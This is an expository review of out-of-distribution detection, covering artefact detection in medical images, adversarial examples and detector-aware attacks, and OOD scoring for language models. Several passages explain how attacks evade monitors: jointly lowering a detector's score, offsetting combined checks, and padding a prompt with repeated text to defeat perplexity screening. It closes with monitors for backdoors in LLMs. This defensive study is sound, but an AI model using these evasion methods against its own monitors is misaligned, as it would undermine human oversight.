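The network diagnosed some images correctly with the artefact present but incorrectly after it was removed. When Anthony and Kamnitsas used the class probability to reject uncertain predictions, these lucky cases made up a larger share of the accepted predictions on images with artefacts. A hospital might conclude from the improved accuracy that the network copes well with rulers, and then see it fail when rulers no longer coincide with the right diagnosis.

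### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

Anthony and colleagues found that small artefacts were easier to detect when their colour resembled the network's region of interest, the part of the picture that matters for its task. Engineers usually expect the opposite, that an artefact is easier to detect the less it resembles the training data. The researchers named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to see a person in a black gorilla suit walk past. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching.

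The study covered 40 detection methods in 3,795 configurations, on seven benchmarks and three network architectures. The researchers labelled the artefacts in 11,355 images by colour and repeated the tests with 25 random seeds. They measured similarity as the distance between average colours, each written as three numbers for red, green and blue. The average mole was (176, 116, 77). Red colour charts, which doctors place beside a mole for reference, averaged (222, 52, 57), and their distance from the mole colour is

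$$\sqrt{(222-176)^2 + (52-116)^2 + (57-77)^2} = 81.3$$

For the charts, any colour at a distance of less than 90 counted as similar. Red, orange and yellow were therefore similar, while blue, green, black (at a distance of 124.2) and white or grey were dissimilar.

With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The inks that are harder to detect also cause errors, which matters for patients. Anthony and colleagues report in their conference slides that a ResNet-18's diagnostic accuracy was 90.8% on in-distribution photographs and 74.3% on OOD ones.

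The best evidence that the training task affects detection comes from chest X-rays. The researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added a square covering 1% of the image (about 22 by 22 pixels out of 224 by 224) at a random position. Changing the square from very bright to very dark lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by 6.31% on average. When they trained new networks on images with the hearts darkened, the effect reversed, and changing the square from dark to bright lowered the AUROC by 4.28%. The squares were the same in both cases, so the reversal must come from the training images. It could reflect what the networks learned to rely on, as the researchers suggest, or just the different mix of brightness in the new training set.

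### Is colour really the cause?

Photographs with red ink may differ from those with black ink in other ways, such as the clinic that took them. To isolate the effect of colour, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts in the mole photographs while preserving their texture. Turning the red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 0.967 to 0.938. Giving the other charts the average colour of a mole raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Both changes are in the predicted direction, and the photographs were the same apart from the colour of the charts, so colour affects detection.

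The size of the effect is less certain. Only 22 photographs contained red ink alone, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. The 25 random seeds show how much the result varies between networks, but not how much it would vary with another 22 photographs. The effect was much weaker for charts, which had a much larger sample, with 947 small charts in similar colours and 1,186 in dissimilar ones. With the Mahalanobis score on ResNet-18, the AUROC fell by 13.3 points from similar to dissimilar ink, but by only 1.3 points for charts. The drop for ink was 27.6 points on VGG-16 and 10.1 points on a vision transformer, while the drop for charts was 0.3 points on both.

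Photographs of metal nuts add little support. The average colours of blue and black ink were almost equally far from the colour of a nut, at distances of 40.9 and 45.1. The paper calls blue the similar colour when it lists these distances but black when it reports the results.

Detection also depends on the choice of layer. At some layers of ResNet-18, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black. For each kind of artefact, the researchers reported results from the setting that detected that artefact best, so the figures are upper bounds on what an engineer could expect.

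### High-variance directions and a remedy

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to colour's tendency to vary along high-variance feature directions, to which the Mahalanobis score gives little weight. For example, a shift of 10 along a direction with variance 100 adds only 1 to the score, while a shift of 3 along a direction with variance 1 adds 9. A large colour change could therefore add very little to the score.

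To test this, they found the principal components of the training features and measured how well each component separated artefacts of similar colour from those of dissimilar colour. If *A<sub>k</sub>* is the AUROC of component *k* for this task, its sensitivity to colour is

$$I_k = \max(A_k,\; 1-A_k)$$

which is 0.5 for a component unrelated to colour and 1 for one that separates the colours perfectly. At one early layer of ResNet-18, components with higher variance tended to have higher sensitivity, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This is a moderate relationship, and many components do not follow it.

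The explanation also seems incomplete. If the score merely discounted colour, red and black ink would be about equally easy to detect. Something else must make black ink harder, and the remedy offers a clue about what. The researchers took the five components most sensitive to colour, placed them in the columns of a matrix *U*, and removed them from every feature vector *h*:

$$h_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,h$$

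They chose the components using colour charts and then tested the scores on ink. The table gives the AUROC before and after the removal. The FeatureNorm and NAN scores are based on the size of the activations, and the XOOD-M score is based on extreme activation values.

| Score | Similar ink, before | Similar ink, after | Dissimilar ink, before | Dissimilar ink, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.758 |
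| FeatureNorm | 0.751 | 0.753 | 0.529 | 0.745 |
| NAN | 0.756 | 0.753 | 0.485 | 0.768 |
| XOOD-M | 0.808 | 0.685 | 0.639 | 0.610 |

For the first three scores, the gap almost disappeared because dissimilar ink became easier to detect. The removed directions must therefore have been making that ink harder to detect, either by adding noise or by making its features look more normal than those of ordinary photographs. XOOD-M got worse at detecting both kinds of ink, and on colour charts its AUROC fell from above 0.84 to about 0.60.

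Removing too many components can also hurt detection. Removing ten instead of five lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 0.54 for similar ink and 0.59 for dissimilar ink, probably because the extra components carried information that the score depends on. Engineers also need example artefacts with colour labels to choose the components. The calculation adds only about two milliseconds per image.

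A simpler idea is to vary the colours during training so that the network depends on them less. Strong random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points for both kinds of ink, but left a gap of 12 points between the two inks. These changes also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.

### Comparing groups of detectors

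On the real ink and charts, AUROC dropped from similar to dissimilar colours by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based methods, 1.5 for confidence-based methods and 6.8 for external methods, which use a separate model. The external methods varied so much (standard deviation 7.7 points) that their average is a poor estimate for any one of them.

These groups do not match the input, latent and output spaces. Anthony and colleagues class methods that use the last hidden layer as confidence-based, so that group includes ViM. One of the five external methods is a normalizing flow that they trained on the classifier's hidden features rather than on raw images. The table shows the AUROC of four scores on ResNet-18.

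| Score | Similar ink | Dissimilar ink | Similar charts | Dissimilar charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| ViM | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The highest class probability's performance barely changed with colour, but it can still be a poor detector. It was close to chance on the charts, where the Mahalanobis score was nearly perfect, but did better than the Mahalanobis score on dissimilar ink (0.69 against 0.64). An engineer who had tested only with red ink would have chosen the Mahalanobis score and done worse on purple and black ink, which are far more common.

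The comparison also gives methods with more settings more chances to score well. The researchers tried 330 settings of the nearest-neighbour score on ResNet-18 and kept the best for each artefact, while the highest class probability has only one setting.

Of the 40 methods, only a diffusion-model score based on squared pixel error showed no drop on any of the three mole benchmarks. This fits the idea that a score in the input space need not share the classifier's weaknesses. But the diffusion score took 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 12 milliseconds for the Mahalanobis score.

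Two other external methods, Deep SVDD and Foreign Patch Interpolation, also work on the images themselves but showed clear drops. Neither learned to tell malignant from benign moles, so the classifier's region of interest cannot explain their results. Mole-coloured artefacts may stand out in these photographs for another reason, such as how colour normally varies across skin.

### Detection and the share of the picture covered

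Larger artefacts should be easier to detect, at least in the input space, where they change more pixels. The colour charts support this. Anthony and colleagues excluded charts that covered 10% or more of the picture because detection was almost perfect whatever their colour. Colour therefore matters mainly for small artefacts.

Clouds can cover any fraction of a satellite image, so they can test whether a score rises with the amount of occlusion. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) trained a diffusion model only on cloud-free images and scored new ones by reconstruction error. The score tended to rise with cloud cover, but average pixel brightness tracked cloud cover even better. Brightness works here because clouds are white, and it would fail for a dark occluder such as smoke over pale ground.

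Nobody seems to have measured detection in all three spaces while gradually covering more of the same images. The cloud experiment used only the input space, and the recognition studies varied how much was covered but measured accuracy rather than detection. It is therefore unclear how large an occluder must be before it can be detected in each space, or how much that depends on whether it covers the object or the background.

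A system can also detect occlusion directly, without testing whether the image is out-of-distribution. Street scenes often contain half-hidden people, so a network may have seen many of them in training and still benefit from a warning. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) use two estimates of a pedestrian's distance from the camera. The first comes from the height of an object detector's box around the person, since someone who appears half as tall is about twice as far away. The second is a depth network's estimate of the distance to the nearest surface inside the box. If a car hides the person's legs, the box usually still spans the whole person, but the nearest surface belongs to the car, so the second estimate is shorter than the first.

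In one street scene, the two distance estimates for a fully visible pedestrian were 10.5 and 10.7 metres. For an occluded pedestrian, the estimate based on height was 20.8 metres, while the depth network's estimate was 13.6 metres. To rank pedestrians by this disagreement, the researchers multiply the nearest depth by the height of the bounding box in pixels. A low product suggests occlusion. The method requires no training on occluded examples.

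The AUROC was 0.91 for heavily occluded pedestrians and 0.78 for partly occluded ones. Occluded pedestrians tended to be farther away, but the AUROC for heavy occlusion stayed between 0.89 and 0.93 when the researchers compared only pedestrians at similar distances. However, the method can warn only about people the object detector has found, and the detector missed 27% of those who were largely hidden.

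## Adversarial examples

An adversarial example usually changes almost every pixel by an amount too small to notice, whereas an occluder changes part of a picture a great deal. The adversarial change is hard to find in the pixels, grows as it passes through the layers, and can produce an output that looks like an ordinary, confident prediction.

### Small changes that add up

A network can react strongly to tiny changes because it adds up thousands of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows this with a linear model that multiplies the input *x* by weights *w*. Adding a change *η* to the input gives

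$$w\cdot(x+\eta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\eta$$

Suppose the input has *n* numbers, the weights have an average size of *m*, and each input number moves by *ε* in the direction that raises the result. The result then rises by *εmn*, which grows with *n* even though each input number moves by only *ε*.

A linear model might compute a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a photograph, where each value is between 0 and 1 and each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Suppose each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the sum rises by 5.9. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by only 0.015.

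Now suppose the result is the logit for "malignant" in a two-class mole classifier, where benign moles usually get about −3 and malignant ones about 3. The aligned change moves a benign mole's logit from −3 to 2.9, which raises the predicted probability of malignancy from 0.05 to 0.95. The classifier's diagnosis changes from benign to malignant, but its confidence stays at about 95%.

An input monitor would barely detect the change. If the pixel values are independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, the change adds 37 to the squared distance from the mean, which already varies by about 549 from one photograph to the next. The AUROC is 0.52. The input still contains evidence of the change, and a detector that computed *w*·*x* would measure a large difference. But *w*·*x* is the classifier's own logit, and a logit of 2.9 is normal for a malignant mole.

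The number of pixels matters a lot in this example. The aligned change moves the logit by 6.1 times its usual variation in the photograph, but by only 0.87 times in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. These figures are only illustrative, because pixels in real images are correlated and real networks are not linear. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also found in experiments that adversarial examples consistently become easier to construct as the input gets larger, but it leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of neural networks.

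### Growth through the layers

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes how each layer of a deep network can amplify the adversarial change it receives from the layer before. Random noise of similar strength has a much smaller effect. *DAFAR* (2021) compared random noise with two standard attacks, FGSM and PGD, on 1,000 handwritten digits. FGSM alters the image in a single step, while PGD does so in many small steps and is usually stronger. Random noise moved the activations in deep layers by an average distance of 36, FGSM by 103 and PGD by 96.

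The activations also move towards the wrong class. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2019) took the activations of handwritten digits at four layers of a VGG16 network and gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour among unaltered images. The table shows how often that label was correct.

| Images | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 |
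|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.5% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Altered with FGSM | 69.2% | 44.5% | 26.4% | 23.3% |

With PGD, the share had already fallen to 18% at layer 7 and reached 5% at layer 13. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which is easy to see on a digit, so the effect in the early layers may be larger than it would be with a subtler change.

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, found a similar drift after a barely visible change to the input. They trained a generator to reconstruct a picture from a layer's activations, then applied it to an attacked photograph of a Siamese cat that a ResNet-101 classified as a mountain lion. The reconstructions changed gradually from cat to mountain lion across the layers. The attack had the most effect at layers that had discarded the most information about the input. The study examined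 individual pictures, so it does not measure how common the drift is.

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021), retraining only the early layers on adversarial examples made networks much less susceptible, while retraining only the late layers did not make them robust. The error therefore seems to start in the early layers, even though it becomes obvious in the late ones. The paper also reports that attacked images produce new activation patterns in late layers, not just copies of another class's patterns. This is compatible with the nearest-neighbour results, which show which class is closest but not how close it is.

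Other evidence suggests that the growth is less even than a gradual drift. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compared original and altered images in 12 combinations of network and dataset. They measured the mean squared change in the activations at each layer and the factor by which it grew from one layer to the next. They used harmless crops, mirror reversals and noise to set a limit for normal growth at each step. Growth exceeded at least one limit for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest growth factor was 70% of the sum of all the factors. With eight steps, this could mean a factor of 16 at one step and 1 at each of the others.

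The step with the largest growth varied with the network and dataset. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was usually the last step, from the final hidden layer to the logits. For networks trained on ImageNet, it came late in the hidden layers of ResNets but was the very first step in VGG networks. No single layer is therefore best to monitor. A detector that uses only the last hidden layer may also compare the image with the wrong class and find it normal. Disagreement between layers is a more promising sign, since an altered image of a cat may still resemble a cat in early layers and a mountain lion in later ones. However, Yun and colleagues measured growth by comparing each image with its original, which a detector in use doesn't have.

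### Sixteen detectors under attack

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez et al., 2024) tests 16 post-hoc detectors, including most of the scores from earlier sections. Post-hoc detectors can be added to a network after training. The paper measures how well each one separates attacked images from ordinary ones, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

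Besides FGSM and PGD, the attacks included DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and a version of PGD that makes visible changes within one small patch. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, PGD changed each pixel by at most 4/255 and succeeded on 99.97% of images. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors on that network. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class.

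| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Energy | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| ViM | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Under PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.06, which is far worse than chance. Energy rated the attacked image as more normal than the ordinary one in about 999 of every 1,000 pairs. PGD keeps altering the image after the label has changed, so the image ends up deep inside the wrong class, and the classifier is more confident about it than about a typical photograph. This is the same failure as shift B in the example with 500 coordinates.

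Reversing the energy score would detect PGD almost perfectly, but its AUROC for DeepFool would fall to 0.36. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, much as in shift C. On CIFAR-10, the highest class probability detected DeepFool with an AUROC of 0.87. An attacked image can therefore have suspiciously high or low confidence, depending on the attack.

Only the two Mahalanobis scores clearly detected PGD. They also did best on the smaller images, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 and 0.77 on CIFAR-100. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the scores' use of the covariance. PGD is designed to change the label, not to preserve the usual relations between activations, so it may produce combinations that are rare under the covariance. ViM also uses hidden activations, but its logit term probably outweighed them here.

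The plain Mahalanobis score was no better than chance against FGSM and DeepFool on ImageNet, so a near-perfect result against one attack is weak evidence of good performance against another. The study also reports figures for a vision transformer, Swin-T, but they are identical to those for a ResNet-18 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. This is probably a copying error, and it leaves open whether the pattern holds for transformers.

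Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels for testing a detector:

1. Test it against strong attacks, with settings that do not weaken them.
2. Go beyond a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to larger networks and more realistic images.
3. Plan for countermeasures, since attackers have quickly broken many new defences.
4. Test it against attacks adapted to the detector itself.

They recommend at least the first level for every OOD detector, even one meant for natural shifts, and do not regard the fourth level as the ultimate goal. Their own experiments cover the first two. All of their attacks target only the classifier, so the 16 detectors failed against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

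### Attackers who take the detector into account

An attacker who knows about a detector tries to make the classifier err while keeping the OOD score below the threshold. A detector can do very well against attackers who only try to fool the classifier and still fail against those who also try to evade detection.

Yun and colleagues tested their own detector against both kinds. It makes two checks. For the hidden layers, small extra networks learn from ordinary images to reconstruct earlier activations from those of the last hidden layer, and large errors raise the score. For the output, the detector transforms the image slightly and measures how much the class probabilities change compared with the hidden activations. It then converts both results to a standard normal scale and adds their squares:

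$$s(x) = a(x)^2 + b(x)^2$$

Squaring means that an unusually low result raises the score as much as an unusually high one.

The detector did well against attackers who did not take it into account. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was above 0.99 for FGSM and 0.96 for Square, an attack that works only by querying the classifier. In one test with FGSM, however, it detected 87% of attacked images at a false alarm rate of 5% but only 58% at 1%.

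The researchers tested the classifier and detector together on images that the classifier had originally labelled correctly. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier was still right or the detector raised an alarm. With pixel changes of up to 8/255 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the system stopped 97.6% of attacks that queried only the classifier. When the attack also tried to lower the detector's score, the system stopped between 20.7% and 23.4%. The two attacks differ in both strength and aim, so not all of the drop comes from knowledge of the detector. Accepting more false alarms helped, but the system still missed at least a quarter of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 50%, which few operators could tolerate.

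### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect that someone has altered an image than to classify the image correctly. A detector is robust on an image *x* at distance *ε* if it accepts and correctly classifies *x*, and either rejects or correctly classifies every input within *ε* of *x*. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance *ε*/2.

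Given an altered image within *ε*/2 of *x*, the classifier runs the detector and uses the label if the detector accepts the image. Otherwise, the classifier searches within *ε*/2 of the altered image for any input that the detector accepts. At least one exists, namely *x*. Whatever the search finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from *x*, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at *ε*/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at *ε*, but the detector's accuracy on unaltered images may fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

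The result concerns the worst input within a given distance, not the average success of particular attacks. The distance has to obey the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of a patch's size does not, so the proof does not cover adversarial patches. Most importantly, the search may take an impractical amount of computation. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good, fast detector, but such a detector would imply an equally robust but slow classifier that needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that this should surprise us, because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does.

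This gives a way to check published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, Lee and colleagues' results for their Mahalanobis detector imply a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on at least 81% of images with changes of up to 10/255, while the best classifier then known reached 59%. Such a claim could reflect a breakthrough, but most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of the defences.

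Where researchers can prove robustness mathematically, results for detecting and classifying adversarial examples match closely. One certified detector on CIFAR-10 has a proven accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8/255, and one certified classifier has 39% for changes of up to 4/255.

The same check applies to Yun and colleagues' best reported result. When they added their detector to a classifier trained on adversarial examples, the system stopped about 93% of detector-aware attacks with changes of up to 8/255, at a false alarm rate of 5%. If the classifier gets 90% of ordinary images right, this implies a robust accuracy of at least 0.93 × 0.90 − 0.05 ≈ 79% at 4/255, which matches the best result Tramèr cites for classifiers trained without extra data. The claim could therefore be true, but stronger attacks may well reduce the share of attacks stopped.

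### Does watching several spaces help?

A second check gives an attacker another condition to satisfy. Yun and colleagues tested their two checks separately and then together, each time against an attack that targeted the checks in use. The table shows the share of attacks stopped on CIFAR-10.

| Checks in use | 5% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers only | 17.2% | 56.2% |
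| Output only | 17.1% | 55.3% |
| Both | 33.7% | 80.8% |

Using both checks roughly doubled the protection at the stricter threshold, although two-thirds of attacks still got through. With a different attack method and 50% false alarms, the hidden-layer check alone stopped 75.6% of attacks aimed at it, both checks together stopped 68.5%, and the output check alone stopped 46.5%. Adding the weaker output check made the system easier to defeat because, with a single combined score, an attacker can offset a bad result on one check with a good result on the other.

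The two checks also differ in how much they conflict with the attacker's main aim. For 99.8% of successful PGD examples, small changes that would make the classification worse tended to raise the hidden-layer score. The output score showed no consistent conflict of this kind. A check constrains an attacker most when evading it makes the classifier more likely to be right, so the number of spaces monitored is a poor measure of safety.

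Adding the input space is meant to catch OOD inputs whose hidden activations are almost the same as a normal input's. *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) showed that such inputs exist, and no score based on those activations or on the output can tell them from normal inputs. The paper argues that comparing an input with its reconstruction would still reveal the difference, but it did not test this. Tramèr's theorem also applies to detectors that combine several spaces, because it treats the detector as a black box.

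A detector tuned for attacks can also flag harmless changes. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms on clean images, the combined score of Yun and colleagues flagged 79% of pixelated images and 35% of images with random noise, but only about 5% of those with altered brightness or contrast. Resetting the threshold using images with the same kind of change brought each rate back to about 5%.

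## Language models: prompts, hidden states and answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input space is the text it receives, and its latent space holds a vector of activations for every token at every layer. Its output space contains the finished answer and the probabilities for the next token. These spaces overlap more than in an image classifier, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one.

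### Perplexity

The usual score for text is perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of "the mole itches" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, each based on the tokens before it. Their product is 0.001, the average of their natural logarithms is −2.30, and the perplexity is *e*<sup>2.30</sup> = 10. This means the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If the last word is instead "sings", with a probability of 0.00002, the perplexity rises to 100. Dividing by *T*, the number of tokens, keeps long texts from looking out-of-distribution just because they are long.

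Perplexity can be an input score or an output score. The perplexity of a prompt measures how likely the input is, as PixelCNN does for an image. The perplexity of an answer *y*, computed from *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>), measures the model's confidence in its output, much like the highest class probability of a classifier. The two scores can differ, for example when a model responds to a strange prompt with a stock phrase, which gives the prompt a high perplexity and the answer a low one.

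### Changes of style and changes of topic

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared an input score with an output score on 14 pairs of English datasets. The input score was perplexity under a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on the ID texts. The output score was the highest class probability from a RoBERTa text classifier. Both models had fewer than 120 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, but the reasoning behind the comparison doesn't depend on size.

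They divide a text's features into semantic features *s*, which depend on the label, and background features *b*, such as style or genre, which do not. If *s* and *b* are independent, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(y\,|\,x) = \frac{p(s|y)\,p(b)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(s|y')\,p(b)\,p(y')} = \frac{p(s|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(s|y')\,p(y')}$$

The background term cancels, so a change of style does not affect a perfect classifier's confidence, but it does affect the likelihood *p*(*x*) = *p*(*s*)*p*(*b*). The table gives the AUROC for four of the pairs.

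| Training texts | OOD texts | Main change | Perplexity | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | New classes | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Other categories | New classes | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Style and subject | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Multi-NLI sentence pairs | SNLI sentence pairs | Style and subject | 0.76 | 0.56 |

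Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs where style or subject changed. Confidence did better on both pairs with new classes, but two pairs are weak evidence. The film-review classifier was right on 94.4% of the business reviews, a slightly higher rate than on film reviews, so there was little reason for its confidence to fall.

Perplexity can fail to detect OOD texts that contain repetition, because a language model predicts a phrase more easily once it has already appeared. When the OOD texts were Multi-NLI pairs with "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.20. For example, if a sentence of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 30 and 20 added tokens have a perplexity of 2, the whole text has a perplexity of √(30 × 2) ≈ 7.7. An attacker could hide a strange prompt by adding repeated text to it.

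Li and colleagues tested output scores on Multi-NLI again in 2025, using BART, another pretrained language model. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their OOD inputs came from SNLI, whose sentences are image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. For the highest class probability, maximum logit, entropy and energy, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% on SNLI and between 82.6% and 88.4% on QNLI. The main text gives a figure above 92% for QNLI, which doesn't match the paper's detailed results.

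A score that ignored its input would have an FPR95 of 95%, so these scores were useless on SNLI. The harm may be limited, though, because SNLI uses the same three labels, and the RoBERTa classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on Multi-NLI was still right on 80.4% of SNLI pairs, compared with 84.8% of Multi-NLI pairs. The misses on QNLI are more worrying because its task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, which the three labels don't fit.

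### Hidden states and perplexity in generated text

Perplexity is a much worse detector when it measures a model's confidence in its own answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC articles and then gave it other texts. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

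Their alternative averages the last layer's hidden vectors over all the tokens of a text and computes the Mahalanobis distance between this average and the training texts. A relative version then subtracts the average's distance to a broad collection of web text. For example, a summary at a squared distance of 900 from the BBC training data and 700 from the web data scores 200. A summary at 600 and 750 scores −150 and looks normal. The table gives the AUROC of scores computed from the model's summaries.

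| OOD texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

On average, the model was more confident in its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than in its summaries of BBC articles. Its perplexity also became a poor predictor of quality. The rank correlation between low perplexity and human ratings was 0.26 for summaries of BBC articles and only 0.07 for summaries of chat dialogues.

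Hidden states did not reveal every shift. In a translation experiment, no score had an AUROC above about 0.51 on legal texts. Nearly half of the distinct words in those texts also occurred in the training data, and the model translated them well, so there may have been little need to flag them.

Averaging over tokens can also erase a shift. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate them. The paper's method learns from ID texts which tokens to weight more heavily. If it favours tokens close to (1, 1), the weighted average of an ID text moves to about (1, 1). The two tokens of an OOD text are about equally far from (1, 1), so they get similar weights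 and their average stays near (0, 0).

On the summarisation task, this raised the average AUROC of scores computed from the input's hidden states to 0.989, compared with 0.884 for the Mahalanobis distance. FPR95 on CNN and Daily Mail articles fell from 92% to 13%. The perplexity of the summaries had an average AUROC of 0.638.

Perplexity was more competitive in translation, at 0.723 compared with 0.774 for the new method on the output's hidden states. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the tasks. A text has many good summaries, so a summarisation model can spread probability over many wordings even on familiar input, while a sentence has fewer good translations. This can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity had an AUROC of 0.913 on computing texts in their experiment and only 0.343 on the same collection in Ren and colleagues' experiment. Both groups trained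 a Transformer of the same standard size on the same English–French data, but for very different numbers of steps. Perplexity's performance therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

### Which training distribution?

A large language model trained on much of the web has no clear training distribution, unlike a summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles. Developers often keep the data secret, and the data are so broad that it is hard to find texts that are certainly unlike them. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) attributes the blurry boundary between ID and OOD to this breadth. Training also has several phases, and whether a text counts as in-distribution can depend on the phase. For example, a polite exchange between a user and an assistant may be rare in web text but typical of the data later used to train the model to answer questions.

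This is also a practical problem, because a Mahalanobis score needs the mean and covariance of the training activations. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use the model's weights to calculate the point in the last hidden layer where the logits of all tokens are as equal as possible, and substitute it for the unknown mean. They then measure how close a hidden state is to the weight vector of the predicted token. On multiple-choice questions answered by a small Llama model, this score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.661, compared with 0.628 when they estimated the mean from sample questions and 0.632 for perplexity. These results are modest, and detecting wrong answers is not the same as detecting OOD prompts, because a model can err on a familiar kind of question and answer an unfamiliar one correctly.

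Most other methods replace the training distribution with a reference set that an operator chooses. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 acceptable prompts. Its detector turns texts into vectors with three separate embedding models and flags those that lie in unusual positions relative to the acceptable prompts. It is an input monitor because it does not use the protected model's hidden states. When set to catch 95% of the texts in a collection of offensive posts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of acceptable prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best rival. Some of this success may come from recognising the genre, since social media posts also differ in style from requests to an assistant.

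Other detectors do use a language model's hidden states. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a model that screens prompts as safe or unsafe and whose training set is known. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how the last token's activations change from each layer to the next. If *δ* is this change, the score for a layer is

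$$s = \left\lVert\frac{\delta-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on clean reference texts. Backdoors showed up most clearly in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2, so the method monitors all layers. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* also follows changes between layers, using a small extra model to notice when a conversation leaves a permitted domain.

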